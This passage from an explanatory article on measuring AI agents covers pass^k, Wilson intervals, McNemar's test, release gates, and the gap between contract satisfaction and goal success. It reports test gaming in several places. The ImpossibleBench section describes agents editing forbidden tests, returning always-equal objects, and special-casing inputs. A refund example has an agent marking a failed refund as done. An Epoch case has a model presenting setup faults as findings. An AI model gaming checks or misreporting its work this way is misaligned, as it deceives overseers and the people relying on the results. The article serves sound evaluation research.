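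C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a, and it is zero if b is larger than a. Of the 120 ways to choose three of the ten runs, 56 contain only passes, so pass^3 is 56/120, or about 0.47. Only two runs failed, so any three include at least one pass, and pass@3 is 1.

| k | pass@k | pass^k |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| 2 | 0.98 | 0.62 |
| 3 | 1 | 0.47 |
| 5 | 1 | 0.22 |
| 8 | 1 | 0.02 |

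pass@k suits work where someone can make several attempts and keep the best, such as writing a program that has good tests. It also helps researchers find out whether a model can do a task at all. It is a bad measure for refunds, because an agent that pays the wrong person twice and then gets it right would score a full pass@3. pass^k asks whether three customers with the same problem would all get the right treatment.

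Cubing the 80% instead of using combinations gives 0.51 rather than 0.47, and this shortcut makes estimates of pass^k too high on average. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021) warns against the equivalent shortcut for pass@k, which makes estimates too low. The combination formulas remove this bias, but ten runs are still little evidence. Here the formula gives a pass^9 of zero, although an agent with a true pass rate of 80% would pass nine times in a row about 13% of the time.

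### The same average can hide different agents

For a whole test set, pass^k must be calculated for each task and then averaged, because two agents with the same average pass rate can have different pass^k scores. Suppose two agents both average 80%. One has an 80% chance of passing each task on any run, so its pass^3 is 51%. The other always passes four fifths of the tasks and always fails the rest, so its pass^3 is 80%. The shop could use the second agent safely if it can recognise the failing fifth in advance and send those cases to a person. That wouldn't work for the first agent, which might fail on any case.

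Real agents fall in between. On CRM-Agent-Bench, Gemini 3.8 Flash averaged 85.53% over three rounds, and Banerjee and colleagues report that it passed 78.20% of the tasks in all three. If every task had been equally hard, we would expect it to pass about 63% in all three, so its failures were concentrated in particular tasks.

Rewording a request can change the result as much as repeating it. *Humanity’s First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, Google, November 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that people find easy, such as how many of the coffee mugs in the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in families of four close variants, and "family pass^4" measures whether a model is consistently right across both repeats and variants. The five best models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try but averaged only 85.8% on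 family pass^4.

Part of that drop is arithmetic, since four independent tries at 97% would all succeed only 89% of the time. The benchmark is also skewed toward questions that models get wrong, because each family grew out of a question that at least one of five models had missed at least once in four tries. It covers only single questions, with no tools or long conversations. The result still gives the shop a reason to test the refund in several wordings, since a customer who writes "you took my money twice" should get the same treatment as one who writes "duplicate charge on my order".

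### How far off a rate could be

Suppose the agent satisfies its contract on 84 of 100 different tasks, with one run each. Another 100 tasks of the same kind would probably give a slightly different number. A common way to express this uncertainty is the Wilson interval. If p is the observed rate and n the number of tasks, its ends are

[p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] ÷ (1 + z²/n)

For a 95% interval, z is 1.96, and 84 passes out of 100 give a range of about 76% to 90%. If the shop drew many fresh samples and calculated an interval from each, about 95% of those intervals would contain the true rate. A simpler formula, p ± z√(p(1 − p)/n), gives nearly the same range here but is unreliable when the pass rate is near 0% or 100%. After 100 passes out of 100, it gives an interval of zero width, which implies that the agent can never fail, while the Wilson interval runs from 96% to 100%.

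Narrowing the interval takes many more tasks. With 336 passes out of 400, the same 84%, the interval is still 80% to 87%, so a requirement of "at least 85%" would remain undecided.

The interval also assumes that the tasks are a random sample of the requests the agent will face. A test set with extra hostile and borderline cases is not a random sample, so its rate can differ from the live rate by much more than the interval indicates. The interval doesn't account for wrong verdicts from checkers either, and these need a separate correction.

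### Repeated runs are not new tasks

The shop might get its 100 runs by running each of 20 tasks five times. Using n = 100 in the formula would then be a mistake, because an agent that fails a task once is likely to fail it again. Ten more runs with a readable payment record also do not test how the agent behaves when the record is unreadable.

We can estimate how much this matters from CRM-Agent-Bench. Gemini 3.8 Flash passed 480 of the 555 tasks in both the second and third rounds, and only 30 tasks changed result between them. That gives a correlation between two runs of the same task, ρ, of about 0.77. Survey statisticians use a standard formula for data grouped in this way, where m is the number of runs per task:

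effective number of runs = total runs ÷ (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

With m = 5 and ρ = 0.77, the shop's 100 runs provide only about as much information as 25 independent runs. An observed rate of 84% would have an interval of roughly 65% to 94%. The correlation will differ for other agents and tasks, but the shop can estimate its own from its repeated runs.

For estimating the average rate, 100 tasks with one run each are better than 20 tasks with five runs each. Repeats are necessary for pass^k, and they help engineers see whether a failure happens occasionally or every time. An easy way to get a valid interval from repeated runs is to give each task a single verdict, such as "passed all three", and count tasks instead of runs. For Gemini's 434 out of 555, this gives an interval of 75% to 81%.

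### What zero breaches can prove

Rates near zero matter most for prohibitions. Suppose the agent completes 100 independent runs and never refunds an unverified customer. If its true breach rate were 3%, it would still complete 100 runs without a breach about 5% of the time (0.97¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05). So at the usual 95% confidence level, 100 runs without a breach can't rule out a breach rate of about 3%. At that rate, a shop that handles 10,000 refunds a month would have about 300 breaches.

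For n clean runs, the limit is roughly 3 ÷ n, so showing that the rate is below 0.1% takes about 3,000 independent clean runs. If the 100 clean runs came from 20 cases with five runs each, and the five runs of each case always agree, the limit is 14%.

A shop can seldom afford 3,000 model runs for each prohibition. For serious prohibitions, it makes more sense to block the action with ordinary code. For example, the payment system could refuse any refund without a recorded identity match. Engineers could then test that code directly instead of inferring the agent's behavior from a sample of runs.

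### Comparing two versions

Suppose an engineer changes the agent's prompt and the rate rises from 75% to 84% on the same 100 tasks. Because both versions did the same tasks, we can look at which tasks changed:

| | New version passes | New version fails |
|---|---|---|
| Old version passes | 70 | 5 |
| Old version fails | 14 | 11 |

The 70 tasks that both versions passed and the 11 that both failed don't help us choose between them. McNemar's test uses only the other 19. If the change made no difference, gains and losses would be equally likely, like heads and tails. With b gains and c losses, Song uses the version

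χ² = (|b − c| − 1)² ÷ (b + c)

With 14 gains and 5 losses, the test statistic is 64/19, or 3.37, which is below the 3.84 needed for significance at the 5% level.

The −1 in the formula corrects for small samples. Without it, the result would rise to 4.26 and cross the threshold. Song recommends an exact calculation when b + c is small, and that gives a p-value of 0.064, which leads to the same conclusion as the corrected formula.

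An improvement is still the most likely explanation of 14 gains against 5 losses, and a nine-point gain would be worth having. If 200 tasks produced the same pattern, with 28 gains and 10 losses, the corrected result would be 7.6 and the evidence would be fairly strong. The engineer should run more tasks before deciding, but should fix the number in advance, because testing until the result becomes significant would make a false positive much more likely. Trying twenty prompts and reporting only the best creates the same problem.

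Some changes between runs are noise. When the same Gemini agent repeated the same tasks on CRM-Agent-Bench, 30 results changed, half of them gains and half losses. Reading five lost tasks may therefore reveal no fault in the new prompt. They are still worth reading, because McNemar's test counts a forgotten amount and an unauthorised refund as one loss each.

### Release gates by scenario

Song deals with unequal losses by setting a separate minimum score for each scenario. Each test case is run k times, with k between 3 and 5, and passes only if every run passes. A scenario's score is the share of its test cases that pass. The minimum scores are listed in the contract's acceptance field, such as 100% for safety rules and 95% for ordinary ones.

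If every case is equally hard, an agent must pass about 99% of single runs to pass 95% of its cases five times in a row.

Song illustrates the reason for separate bars with the agent that moderates product reviews. An engineer edits the prompt because the agent sends too many angry reviews to a person. The test set has 200 cases with five runs each, and the numbers are constructed to illustrate the method, not measured. The table shows how many cases passed all five runs:

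| Cases | Release 42 | Candidate 43 | Candidate 44 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reviews (120) | 114 | 119 | 118 |
| Ambiguous reviews or out-of-date policy (40) | 38 | 38 | 39 |
| Reviews the agent should decide itself (20) | 10 | 17 | 18 |
| Reviews with personal data (20) | 20 | 17 | 20 |
| Overall score, as stated | 91.0% | 93.5% | 95.5% |

Candidate 43, the edited version, raises the overall score from 91.0% to 93.5%, but it also publishes three reviews that contain personal data, such as a customer's email address. The separate threshold for personal data blocks its release, which a team looking only at the overall score would have approved.

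The stated scores for the two candidates don't match the counts, which add up to 95.5% for Candidate 43 and 97.5% for Candidate 44. The overall improvement is therefore larger than stated, which strengthens the example's point. A significance test wouldn't have caught the problem either. If the only changes from Release 42 to Candidate 43 were the 12 gains and 3 losses implied by the table, McNemar's statistic would be 4.27, and the version that leaks personal data would count as a significant improvement.

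In the example, an automatic search then produces Candidate 44 by adding an instruction to prioritize the check for personal data over the reading of the review's tone. Song lets such a search keep a candidate only if it takes no prohibited actions, does at least as well as the current version on every group of scenarios, and does better on at least one. This rule prevents the search from trading privacy for convenience. Applied strictly, it would also reject a good candidate that did worse on one ordinary case by chance.

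Requiring 100% is a sensible release rule, but meeting that bar is weak evidence that breaches never happen, because only 20 cases involve personal data. If a version leaks on 5% of such reviews and treats each review the same way every time, it has about a 36% chance of passing all 20. The five repeats catch versions that leak only occasionally. Adding more varied reviews would help catch versions that always leak on a type of review missing from the current test set.

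Song's full procedure is meant to keep the cost of these runs manageable. After each change to the agent, the team tests it on 5% to 15% of the cases, always including every safety scenario and every failure the team has already fixed. Before release, the team runs the full comparison with the current version on cases nobody has used for tuning. A switch to a new model also counts as a release, even if the provider forced it by retiring the old one.

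Failures found in live use become permanent test cases, and the team is not allowed to drop a failing case to get a release through. The test set therefore tends to get harder over time, so a lower score in June than in March may only reflect harder cases. Song proposes rerunning both the old and the new version whenever the cases change.

### Allowing time to recover

pass^k counts a run as a failure even if the agent made a small slip and corrected it a moment later. Bhardwaj, in the February 2026 paper that extended contracts to whole sessions, proposed a standard that allows for recovery, called (p, δ, k)-satisfaction. It separates hard constraints, which the agent must never break, from soft ones, which it may break briefly.

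| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| p | The minimum probability with which each guarantee must hold |
| δ | The share of soft constraints that may be broken at any step |
| k | The number of steps the agent has to recover |
| T | The length of the session in steps |

An agent meets the standard if both of these hold, provided the contract's preconditions were true at the start:

- **Hard guarantee.** With probability at least p, the agent meets every hard constraint at every step of the session.
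- **Soft guarantee.** With probability at least p, whenever the share of soft constraints met falls below 1 − δ, it returns to at least 1 − δ within k steps.

Suppose the shop has ten soft constraints about tone and clarity and sets δ to 0.1 and k to 3. One broken constraint is always acceptable. If the agent breaks two at step 4, it has until step 7 to get back to one. The recovery period can't run past the end of the session, so an agent that breaks two or more in its last message always fails.

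This k counts steps within one session, and a larger k makes the standard easier to meet. It is unrelated to the k in pass^k, which counts separate runs and makes the test harder as it increases.

The definition sets a requirement for the agent, but evaluators still have to estimate p from sessions. Bhardwaj suggests a p of at least 0.99 for safety-critical work. Showing that with 95% confidence takes 299 independent sessions with no hard violations. In the paper's main test, each model had 30 sessions with a contract. Even if none had a hard violation, 30 sessions would show only that p is at least 0.90.

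Bhardwaj also calculates how much recovery can help. If an agent complies at each step with probability 0.99, it gets through 100 steps without a violation only 37% of the time. If it recovers from 95% of its violations, the chance that it finishes with no unrecovered violations is at least 95%. The improvement comes from counting recovered violations as acceptable, since the agent still commits just as many. Counting them this way is reasonable for a curt reply, which the agent can follow with a friendlier one, but it makes no sense for R1, because an identity check after the refund can't undo the payment.

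### Did the agents without a contract miss violations?

Bhardwaj tested the approach in 1,980 sessions. The main comparison had 420 sessions with seven models. The other sessions covered longer conversations (240), hostile prompts (720) and contracts with parts removed (600). All the sessions used the same ten financial-advice tasks, so the evidence is much less varied than you might expect from the total.

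In the main comparison, half the agents had a contract. They saw its rules in their prompt, a monitor checked each reply, and after a soft violation the software asked the agent to try again. The other agents got neither the rules nor the monitor. GPT-4o-mini judged the replies against six hard and six soft constraints. Each session had six turns:

| Model | Soft violations per session, with contract | Without contract | Hard constraints met, with contract | Without contract |
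|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 6.07 | 0.00 | 100% | 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 6.50 | 0.30 | 94.6% | 91.4% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 6.10 | 0.03 | 99.5% | 99.3% |
| Grok-4 Fast | 6.77 | 0.17 | 98.9% | 98.6% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 5.23 | 0.00 | 100% | 99.7% |
| Mistral Large 3 | 6.83 | 0.20 | 88.2% | 83.8% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 5.57 | 0.00 | 100% | 100% |

Bhardwaj concludes that agents with a contract detect 5.2 to 6.8 soft violations per session that agents without one "miss entirely", and compares this to a test suite that reveals bugs the program already had. An agent without a monitor can't report violations, but the comparison works only if the agents without a contract were committing them.

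The table suggests that those agents didn't break the soft rules about six times per session. Its figures for them come from running their finished sessions through the same evaluator, which should have detected violations at that rate but found 0.30 or fewer. Bhardwaj attributes the low numbers to a lack of monitoring, but that can't explain them, because the evaluator checked the sessions.

The remaining possible explanations are that the contract made the agents' replies worse by these soft standards, or that the evaluation treated the two groups differently. The pattern for GPT-5.2 is suspicious because about six violations in six turns, with very little variation between sessions, looks more like one rule failing on every turn than like separate lapses. To find out which explanation is right, a judge would have to score transcripts from both groups without knowing which group each came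 from. A third group that saw the rules but had no monitor would show which part of the contract made the difference.

The results on hard constraints are easier to interpret. With a contract, the share of hard constraints met rose by 4.5 percentage points for Mistral Large 3 and 3.2 points for Claude Opus 4.6, while the other five models showed no significant change. Hard violations never triggered a retry, so these gains probably came from the models seeing the rules. These percentages still don't estimate p, because they are the average share of constraints met at each step. Mistral broke hard constraints an average of 4.23 times per session with a contract, so the share of its sessions with no hard violation was probably well below 88%.

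## Why a satisfied contract can still miss the goal

An agent can satisfy the refund contract and leave the customer without the money. It can also solve the customer's problem and fail the contract. Each run therefore has two results, the contract's verdict and whether the agent achieved what the requester wanted. Here are 100 invented runs, sorted by both:

| | Goal achieved | Goal missed |
|---|---|---|
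| Contract satisfied | 70 true passes | 10 false passes |
| Contract failed | 6 false failures | 14 true failures |

The contract satisfaction rate is 80% and the goal success rate is 76%. The gap depends only on the two kinds of error:

satisfaction rate − goal success rate = (false passes − false failures) ÷ runs

If the bottom row had 10 false failures and 10 true failures, both rates would be 80%, but the contract's verdicts would be wrong for 20 runs. Matching rates therefore don't prove that the verdicts are right.

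We also have to say whose goal we mean, and in this example it is the shop's, which is to return money it took by mistake and keep the rest. A customer who wrongly believes they were charged twice wants $40 that the shop doesn't owe. An agent that refuses and explains the charges disappoints this customer but does what the shop wants.

### Five causes

| Cause | Refund example | Error |
|---|---|---|
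| An omitted requirement | No clause says how the money must go back. The agent gives $40 in store credit, and the shop owes it to the customer's card. | False pass |
| A check weaker than its clause | R4's checker looks for the amount in outgoing messages. The agent's email goes to an old address and bounces. | False pass |
| A clause that misstates the wish | R2 says $40, but the shop also took a $3 card fee with the second payment. A refund of $40 passes, and the correct refund of $43 fails. | Either |
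| An agent that aims at the check | R2's checker reads the order's refund status. The payment service rejects the refund, so the agent sets the status to "refunded" itself. | False pass |
| A goal that changed during the work | The customer learns that the parcel is lost, and the shop now owes both payments. A refund of $40 passes, and a refund of $80 fails. | Either |

A check can also be stricter than its clause, like the one that demanded the reason code "DUPLICATE", and it then produces false failures.

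The agent that edits the refund status also exploits a weak check, but it has its own row because it can make the weakness matter more often. The shop might accidentally email a dead address once in a thousand runs, but an agent that has learned which field the checker reads can exploit the weakness every time a refund fails.

To tell the causes apart, the shop can give the run and the clauses to someone who hasn't seen the checkers. If that person fails a run that the software passed, a check is too weak. If the person also passes it and the refunds manager is still unhappy, either the clauses are flawed or the goal has changed since the manager approved them. In the "corrupt successes" on τ-bench, agents reached the right final state by breaking policy. The cause there was an omitted requirement, because the benchmark's own check covered only the outcome.

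### Why no author can write down everything

Economists and legal scholars have spent decades studying requirements omitted from agreements between people. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) applies that work to AI. In this literature, a contract is an enforceable agreement that ties rewards to a person's actions. A complete contract would set the reward for every action in every possible state of the world and would align the worker's incentives perfectly with the employer's aims.

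Real contracts leave out conditions even when they look complete. For example, an agreement might call for delivering 100 pounds of peas next Tuesday for $200. The parties probably don't mean to require delivery if a hurricane destroys the crop, or payment if the peas are rotten, but the agreement mentions neither case.

Their reasons for such gaps also apply to the refund contract. The contract's author may never think of store credit, or may think of lost parcels but decide they are too rare to justify an hour of drafting. Some facts, such as whether the customer understood the message, would take too much effort to verify. The parties may also leave gaps deliberately if they expect to know more later and prefer to renegotiate then, or to let a court fill the gap when a dispute arises.

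Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield conclude that misspecified rewards for AI systems are "routine, predictable, and largely unavoidable". They illustrate this with a robot that learns to carry boxes across an empty room. After deployment, a vase stands in its path, and the robot knocks it over because its reward covers only boxes. A person paid per box under a contract that also omits vases would walk around it. They would read an implied term into the contract, because breaking the vase could bring a bill, a bad reputation or embarrassment.

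A general clause against damage wouldn't solve the robot's problem. If the boxes contain equipment for trauma patients and there is no time to go around, most people would let the robot break the vase. But if the patients consider the vase sacred, they might not want it broken even then. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield therefore think that AI systems need a way to consult a community's norms, in addition to the reward the designer writes.

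The argument assumes that the task can present more situations than the contract's author can list, so it fits customer service much better than sorting a list of numbers. The comparison with a human worker is also imperfect, because a worker has their own interests, while an AI agent in principle has only the goal its designer sets. According to Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, a conflict appears once the stated reward differs from what the designer wants. That applies to a task contract if developers train the agent on the contract's verdicts. If the shop only uses the contract to score finished runs and the agent never learns the result, the contract gives the agent no incentive.

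The robot of 2018 also had no information about vases. A language model has been trained on a lot of text about them, and a robot controlled by one would probably avoid this vase without being told to. This improves the agent's behaviour but not the contract, because the checkers still enforce only the written terms. A run that breaks the vase passes if all the boxes arrive, while a run that goes around it and misses the deadline by a minute fails, even if the owner would have preferred the delay.

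### What happens to unmeasured work

A contract can leave out a requirement because nobody can measure it well, and work on the measured requirements may then crowd it out. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield take this argument from the economists Holmström and Milgrom (1991), who use teachers' pay as an example. Schools can easily measure standardised test scores but not creative problem-solving. A teacher whose pay depends on the scores has a reason to spend more time on test preparation and less on everything else, so a fixed salary may work better. In a related example from 1994, a garage that pays mechanics for each completed repair gives them a reason to recommend repairs that customers don't need.

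A simplified version of the model shows what the result depends on. Suppose the teacher puts effort a into test preparation and b into problem-solving, values each unit of either at m, and earns a bonus of w for each unit of a. The cost of the effort is

½a² + ½b² + γab

where γ says how much work on one task adds to the cost of the other. The teacher gains most, after costs, by choosing

a = [w + (1 − γ)m] ÷ (1 − γ²)

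b = [(1 − γ)m − γw] ÷ (1 − γ²)

With m = 6 and γ = 0.5:

| Bonus (w) | Test preparation (a) | Problem-solving (b) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 4 |
| 3 | 8 | 2 |
| 6 | 12 | 0 |

If γ is zero, the two tasks don't compete and b stays at 6 whatever the bonus. If γ is negative, so that practice at one task makes the other easier, the bonus increases both. The bonus therefore does damage only if someone responds to it and has to give up some of one task to do more of the other.

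An AI agent earns no wage and doesn't get tired, so the analogy is weak within a single run. A token limit still creates some competition, because tokens used to satisfy one clause aren't available for anything else. The analogy fits training better. If developers reward a model for passing R1 to R7, they don't directly reward its tone, which could get worse, stay the same, or improve along with the rest.

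The theory best fits the people around the agent. An engineer with one week and a target of 95% will work on the failing clauses and probably leave the unmeasured tone of the replies alone. Holmström and Milgrom's remedy is to weaken the reward for what is easy to measure. The shop shouldn't relax the identity check for this reason, but it could stop setting targets for conversation length if nobody measures whether the customer's problem stays solved.

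### Code that passed its tests, then met a reviewer

Software offers some of the best evidence on false passes, because open-source projects already have people who decide whether to accept a change. These people are called maintainers, and accepting a change into the project is called merging it. METR compared their standard with automated tests in two studies:

| | August 2025 | March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
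| Tasks | 18, from two projects | 95, from three projects |
| AI models | 1 | 5 |
| Reviewers | METR's own staff | 4 active maintainers |
| Reviewed AI patches that had passed the tests | 4 | 265 |
| Reviewed human patches | 0 | 47 |

In the earlier study, METR's *Research Update* (2025), Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the human developers' tests in 38% of its runs, without seeing the tests. METR's staff then reviewed 15 patches and judged that none could go into the project without changes.

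The result is less dramatic than it sounds because 11 of those patches had failed the tests. The four that passed all lacked adequate tests of their own. Three of them had poor documentation, three had formatting or similar errors, and one didn't do the main job correctly. METR estimated that a person would need 26 minutes on average to fix a patch that had passed, about a third of the time the original developers took for a whole task. These patches were useful, though unfinished. A reader commenting on *METR Research Update* on the forum LessWrong added that Claude 3.7 Sonnet was perhaps the most notorious model for ignoring what users want.

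The larger study addresses several of these objections. For METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), maintainers of scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest reviewed 296 AI patches and 47 of the original human patches for SWE-bench Verified problems, without knowing whether a person or a model had written each one. They accepted only 68% of the human patches, all of which their projects had previously merged.

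That 68% reflects noise in the reviewers' verdicts, so METR divided each model's merge rate by it. A model with a merge rate of 34%, for example, gets an adjusted score of 50%. Even after this adjustment, maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the AI patches that passed the tests. On average, the adjusted merge rates were 24 percentage points below the test scores, and the unadjusted rates were 35 points below.

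The adjustment is uncertain because the human rate was estimated from 47 patches. The true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 54% to 80%, and METR's error bars don't include this uncertainty. The model's adjusted score of 50% could therefore be anywhere from 43% to 63%. The setting was also artificial, because the maintainers reviewed old problems without their usual automated tools and may have recognised some of the human patches.

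METR also asked the maintainers how close each patch was to being acceptable. They rated about 85% of the human patches at least 80% of the way to acceptable, so many of their rejections of human patches were over small matters. When METR counted any patch at that level as a success, the AI scores were still about half the test scores, so reviewers' pickiness over final details can't explain most of the gap.

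The maintainers rejected some patches for poor style or for ignoring the project's conventions, which the tests didn't cover. They rejected others because the patches didn't fix the reported problem or broke code elsewhere. Those requirements were obvious, but the tests were too weak to enforce them. GPT-5 did noticeably worse on code quality than the Claude models.

False failures seemed rarer. Maintainers looked at 31 patches that had failed the tests, covering 27 problems, and found valid work on only one problem. With so small a sample, the true share of such problems could be as high as 18%, which is compatible with OpenAI's finding that at least 16% of the whole benchmark has seriously flawed tests or descriptions.

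METR doesn't conclude that the models were unable to write mergeable patches. Each model had one attempt, while human developers usually revise a patch after comments, and better instructions about the project's conventions might have prevented many rejections. The newest model tested was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025. METR also found weak evidence that test scores were rising faster than merge rates, but the difference was not significant when METR included only the models that led the benchmark at their release.

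### An employer's standard

Epoch AI tried something similar with its own office work, such as designing graphics and planning research. In the October 2026 round, six models attempted 11 tasks (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). The two leaders, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the criteria that Epoch applies to its employees (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*). Epoch would still have rejected or revised the work on every task.

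Work can satisfy a contract even when it mistakes a fault in the setup for a result. GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other models and set their token budget so low that 22% of the runs returned no answer, then presented the missing answers as a key finding about the models' abilities. A contract that required an experiment, a table of results and a stated finding would have passed this work. The contract's writer would have needed to add a clause about separating setup faults from results, and would probably have thought of it only after seeing a case like this.

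In November, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reported that six newer models also failed to meet the standard, including the two that lead Epoch's index of benchmark results. A company that picked the top model on that index would still have to check the model's work.

These results slightly understate what models can do, because Epoch removes tasks that models can already do. It dropped a basic chart task after Fable 5.1 began to produce an acceptable chart on most first tries, and Epoch now partly automates that step. The results also reflect only one employer's standard. And because the models didn't first satisfy a contract for these tasks, we can't infer from the scores what share of contract passes would be false.

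The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* has the same limitation but covers freelance projects in many fields, including architecture, video and data analysis. Human evaluators compare each AI deliverable with one from a paid professional, and the AI succeeds if its work is at least as good. The best agent succeeded on 2.5% of projects when the benchmark came out. Claude Fable 5 later reached 15.8%, about double the 8.3% for Claude Opus 4.8, so measurements of the gap between what agents deliver and what clients would accept can go out of date quickly.

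### When the specification and the tests conflict

The reviewers in these studies had to judge whether a pass was false. ImpossibleBench, the October 2025 benchmark with deliberately wrong tests, removes the need for that judgment because no program that follows the task description can pass. Zhong and colleagues altered the tests in two ways. The "one-off" version changes one expected value, so a test might demand 3 when the correct count is 2. The "conflicting" version keeps the correct test and adds a second that contradicts it, so that, for example, the same call has to return both 4 and 5.

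For the larger software tasks, they confirmed this by running the known correct solution and an unchanged copy of the project. They discarded any altered task that either one passed.

| Model | Tasks | Altered tests | Passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | Large software projects | One-off | 76% |
| GPT-5 | Large software projects | Conflicting | 54% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | Large software projects | Conflicting | 50% |
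| o3 | Large software projects | Conflicting | 49% |
| GPT-5 | Short programming problems | One-off | 2.9% |

Agents got these passes in four ways. Some edited the tests, which the instructions forbade. Others returned an object that counts as equal to anything, counted calls so that the same input gave a different output the second time, or wrote a special case for the exact input in the test. On the conflicting software tasks, Claude models edited the tests in more than 79% of their passes, while GPT-5 and o3 regularly used all four methods.

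On the short problems with conflicting tests, GPT-5's pass rate fell from 92% under a loose prompt to 1% under a strict one, which told it to stop and explain if a test looked wrong. The same change cut o3's rate from over 85% to 33%. The prompt had less effect on the larger tasks, where GPT-5 still passed 54% with a strict prompt, against 66% with a looser one. When agents could submit several times and see which tests had failed, the average pass rate on the conflicting software tasks rose from 33% to 38%.

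It may be unfair to call all of this cheating. The loosest prompt included instructions to follow the specification and to pass every test. Agents couldn't do both, so an agent that chose the tests broke one instruction to follow another. But GPT-5 and o3 still passed the tests more than 85% of the time under another prompt that dropped the demand to pass them.

These rates don't estimate how many ordinary passes are false, because an agent on a solvable task can pass by doing the work and has much less reason to look for another way. False passes can also be hard to spot. LLM judges that read the runs caught 86% to 89% of them on the short problems but only 42% to 65% on the software projects.

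The shop could borrow the method by writing a test case in which the clause and the payment record require a $40 refund but a visible checker expects $45. An agent that refunds $45 has followed the checker instead of the clause. The shop should keep such cases out of the satisfaction rate, because an agent can pass them only by violating the clause.

### When the contract is the goal

For some tasks, satisfying the contract always achieves the goal. Suppose a requester wants two whole numbers greater than 1 that multiply to a given number. A program can check any answer exactly, and every answer that passes is what the requester wanted. The same is nearly true of sorting a file or passing on a signed download link unaltered.

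One can recognise these tasks by imagining the strangest result that could pass and asking whether the requester would accept it. They would accept any two factors that pass, but not every refund that passes, because $40 in store credit could pass. The run must also do no harm outside the result, since correct factors don't excuse an agent that took over someone else's computers to find them. Finally, the contract must state the right problem. Proof-checking software is extremely reliable, but it checks the formal statement it receives, which may differ from the theorem the requester had in mind.

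Sometimes the parties agree that the contract is the standard for success. Meyer's courier has done the job if the package arrives within four hours, even if the client later wishes they had asked for two. When a shop buys an agent from a supplier on agreed terms, a run can satisfy those terms and still disappoint the shop. That run is a false pass for the shop's own planning, but the supplier has not breached the contract.

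Most tasks mix exact requirements with ones that depend on interpretation. The refund amount can be exact once the contract states it correctly, but "tells the customer" depends on what a person will understand. The same work can also be a true pass for one requester and a false pass for another. METR points out that many software projects don't need the strict standards of the large, mature ones in its 2025 study. Someone who wants a script to rename 500 photos once, and has a backup, may care only that the names are right. If that script later becomes part of a program that other people maintain, its missing documentation starts to matter, and the old contract no longer describes what the requester wants.

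## Auditing the verdicts: estimating goal success and repairing the contract

We made up the 100 runs, so we knew the true result of each. A real shop has only the contract's verdicts. To learn how often its agent achieves the goal, people have to read and judge a sample of the runs. If they read every run, the shop would have little need for a contract.

### Drawing the sample and judging it

Suppose the agent has handled 1,000 refund requests and satisfied the contract in 800. The shop draws 100 runs at random from the passes and 50 from the failures, because a single draw of 150 from the whole batch would contain only about 30 failures, and with a better agent it might contain three. The draws must be random because if the shop read only the passes that customers complained about, it would greatly overestimate the share of passes that are false.

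The refunds manager should write down the audit question before anyone reads a run. For this task, it could be "Did the agent return the money the shop took by mistake, and keep the rest?" The shop shouldn't ask reviewers whether the run met R1 to R7, because people checking a list of clauses tend to miss whatever the list omits. The manager also decides how long to wait before judging a run, since a bank can reject a refund days after the run ends.

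Some runs can't be judged a success or a failure. In *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents*, Dong, Ma and colleagues (2026) sorted 150 recorded failures of agents that operate websites and desktop programs into four groups: the agent failed, the agent succeeded and the checker was wrong, the task was broken, or the outcome was unclear from the evidence. One broken task was to report the battery level of a simulated computer that had no battery. The shop should leave runs of broken tasks out of its rates and report how many runs were unclear.

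Two people then judge each run independently, without seeing the contract's verdict or the agent's name. A reviewer who knows a run passed may look less carefully for faults. In the larger METR study of code patches, the maintainers knew the patches had passed automated tests. If this made them more lenient, the real gap between test results and maintainers' judgments is wider than METR measured.

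An auditor who can see the verdict may just repeat it. *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models* (2026) tested whether an AI auditor did this. If it were only following the verdict, it would mostly flag tasks the agent had failed as faulty. On most of the benchmarks, it flagged about as many passed tasks as an auditor that hadn't seen the runs, or more. This suggests that this auditor wasn't just repeating the verdict, but hiding the verdict is a simpler way to avoid the problem.

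The shop should also measure how well the two reviewers agree. Suppose each rejects 12 of the 100 passes, and 9 of those are the same runs. They agree on 94 runs, which sounds excellent, but two people who each rejected 12 runs at random would agree on about 79. Cohen's kappa adjusts for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa here is (0.94 − 0.789) ÷ (1 − 0.789), or 0.72, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is agreement no better than chance. A third person can settle the six disputed runs. If kappa is low, the reviewers probably understand the question differently, and the manager should rewrite the question before anyone uses the counts.

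### From the counts to a goal success rate

Let s be the contract satisfaction rate, f the share of passes that are false and m the share of failures that are false. Then

goal success rate = s(1 − f) + (1 − s)m

The first term covers good runs that passed, and the second covers good runs that failed. If the reviewers find 12 false passes among the 100 and 5 false failures among the 50, f is 0.12 and m is 0.10:

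0.80 × 0.88 + 0.20 × 0.10 = 0.724

The agent satisfies the contract 80% of the time and achieves the goal about 72% of the time. With n₁ audited passes and n₂ audited failures, the standard error from the audit is

√[s²f(1 − f)/n₁ + (1 − s)²m(1 − m)/n₂]

which comes to 2.7 percentage points and gives a 95% range of about 67% to 78%. If the shop treats the 1,000 runs as a random sample of future requests, the uncertainty in the 80% raises the standard error to 2.9 points.

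About nine tenths of the audit's variance comes from the passes, so any extra reading should go to them. The exact split between passes and failures matters little, since reading 122 passes and 28 failures would give a standard error of 2.6 points instead of 2.7. The contract's verdicts save a useful amount of work. If the shop ignored them and had people judge 150 runs drawn from the whole batch, the standard error would be 3.6 points, and getting it down to 2.9 would take about 236 runs.

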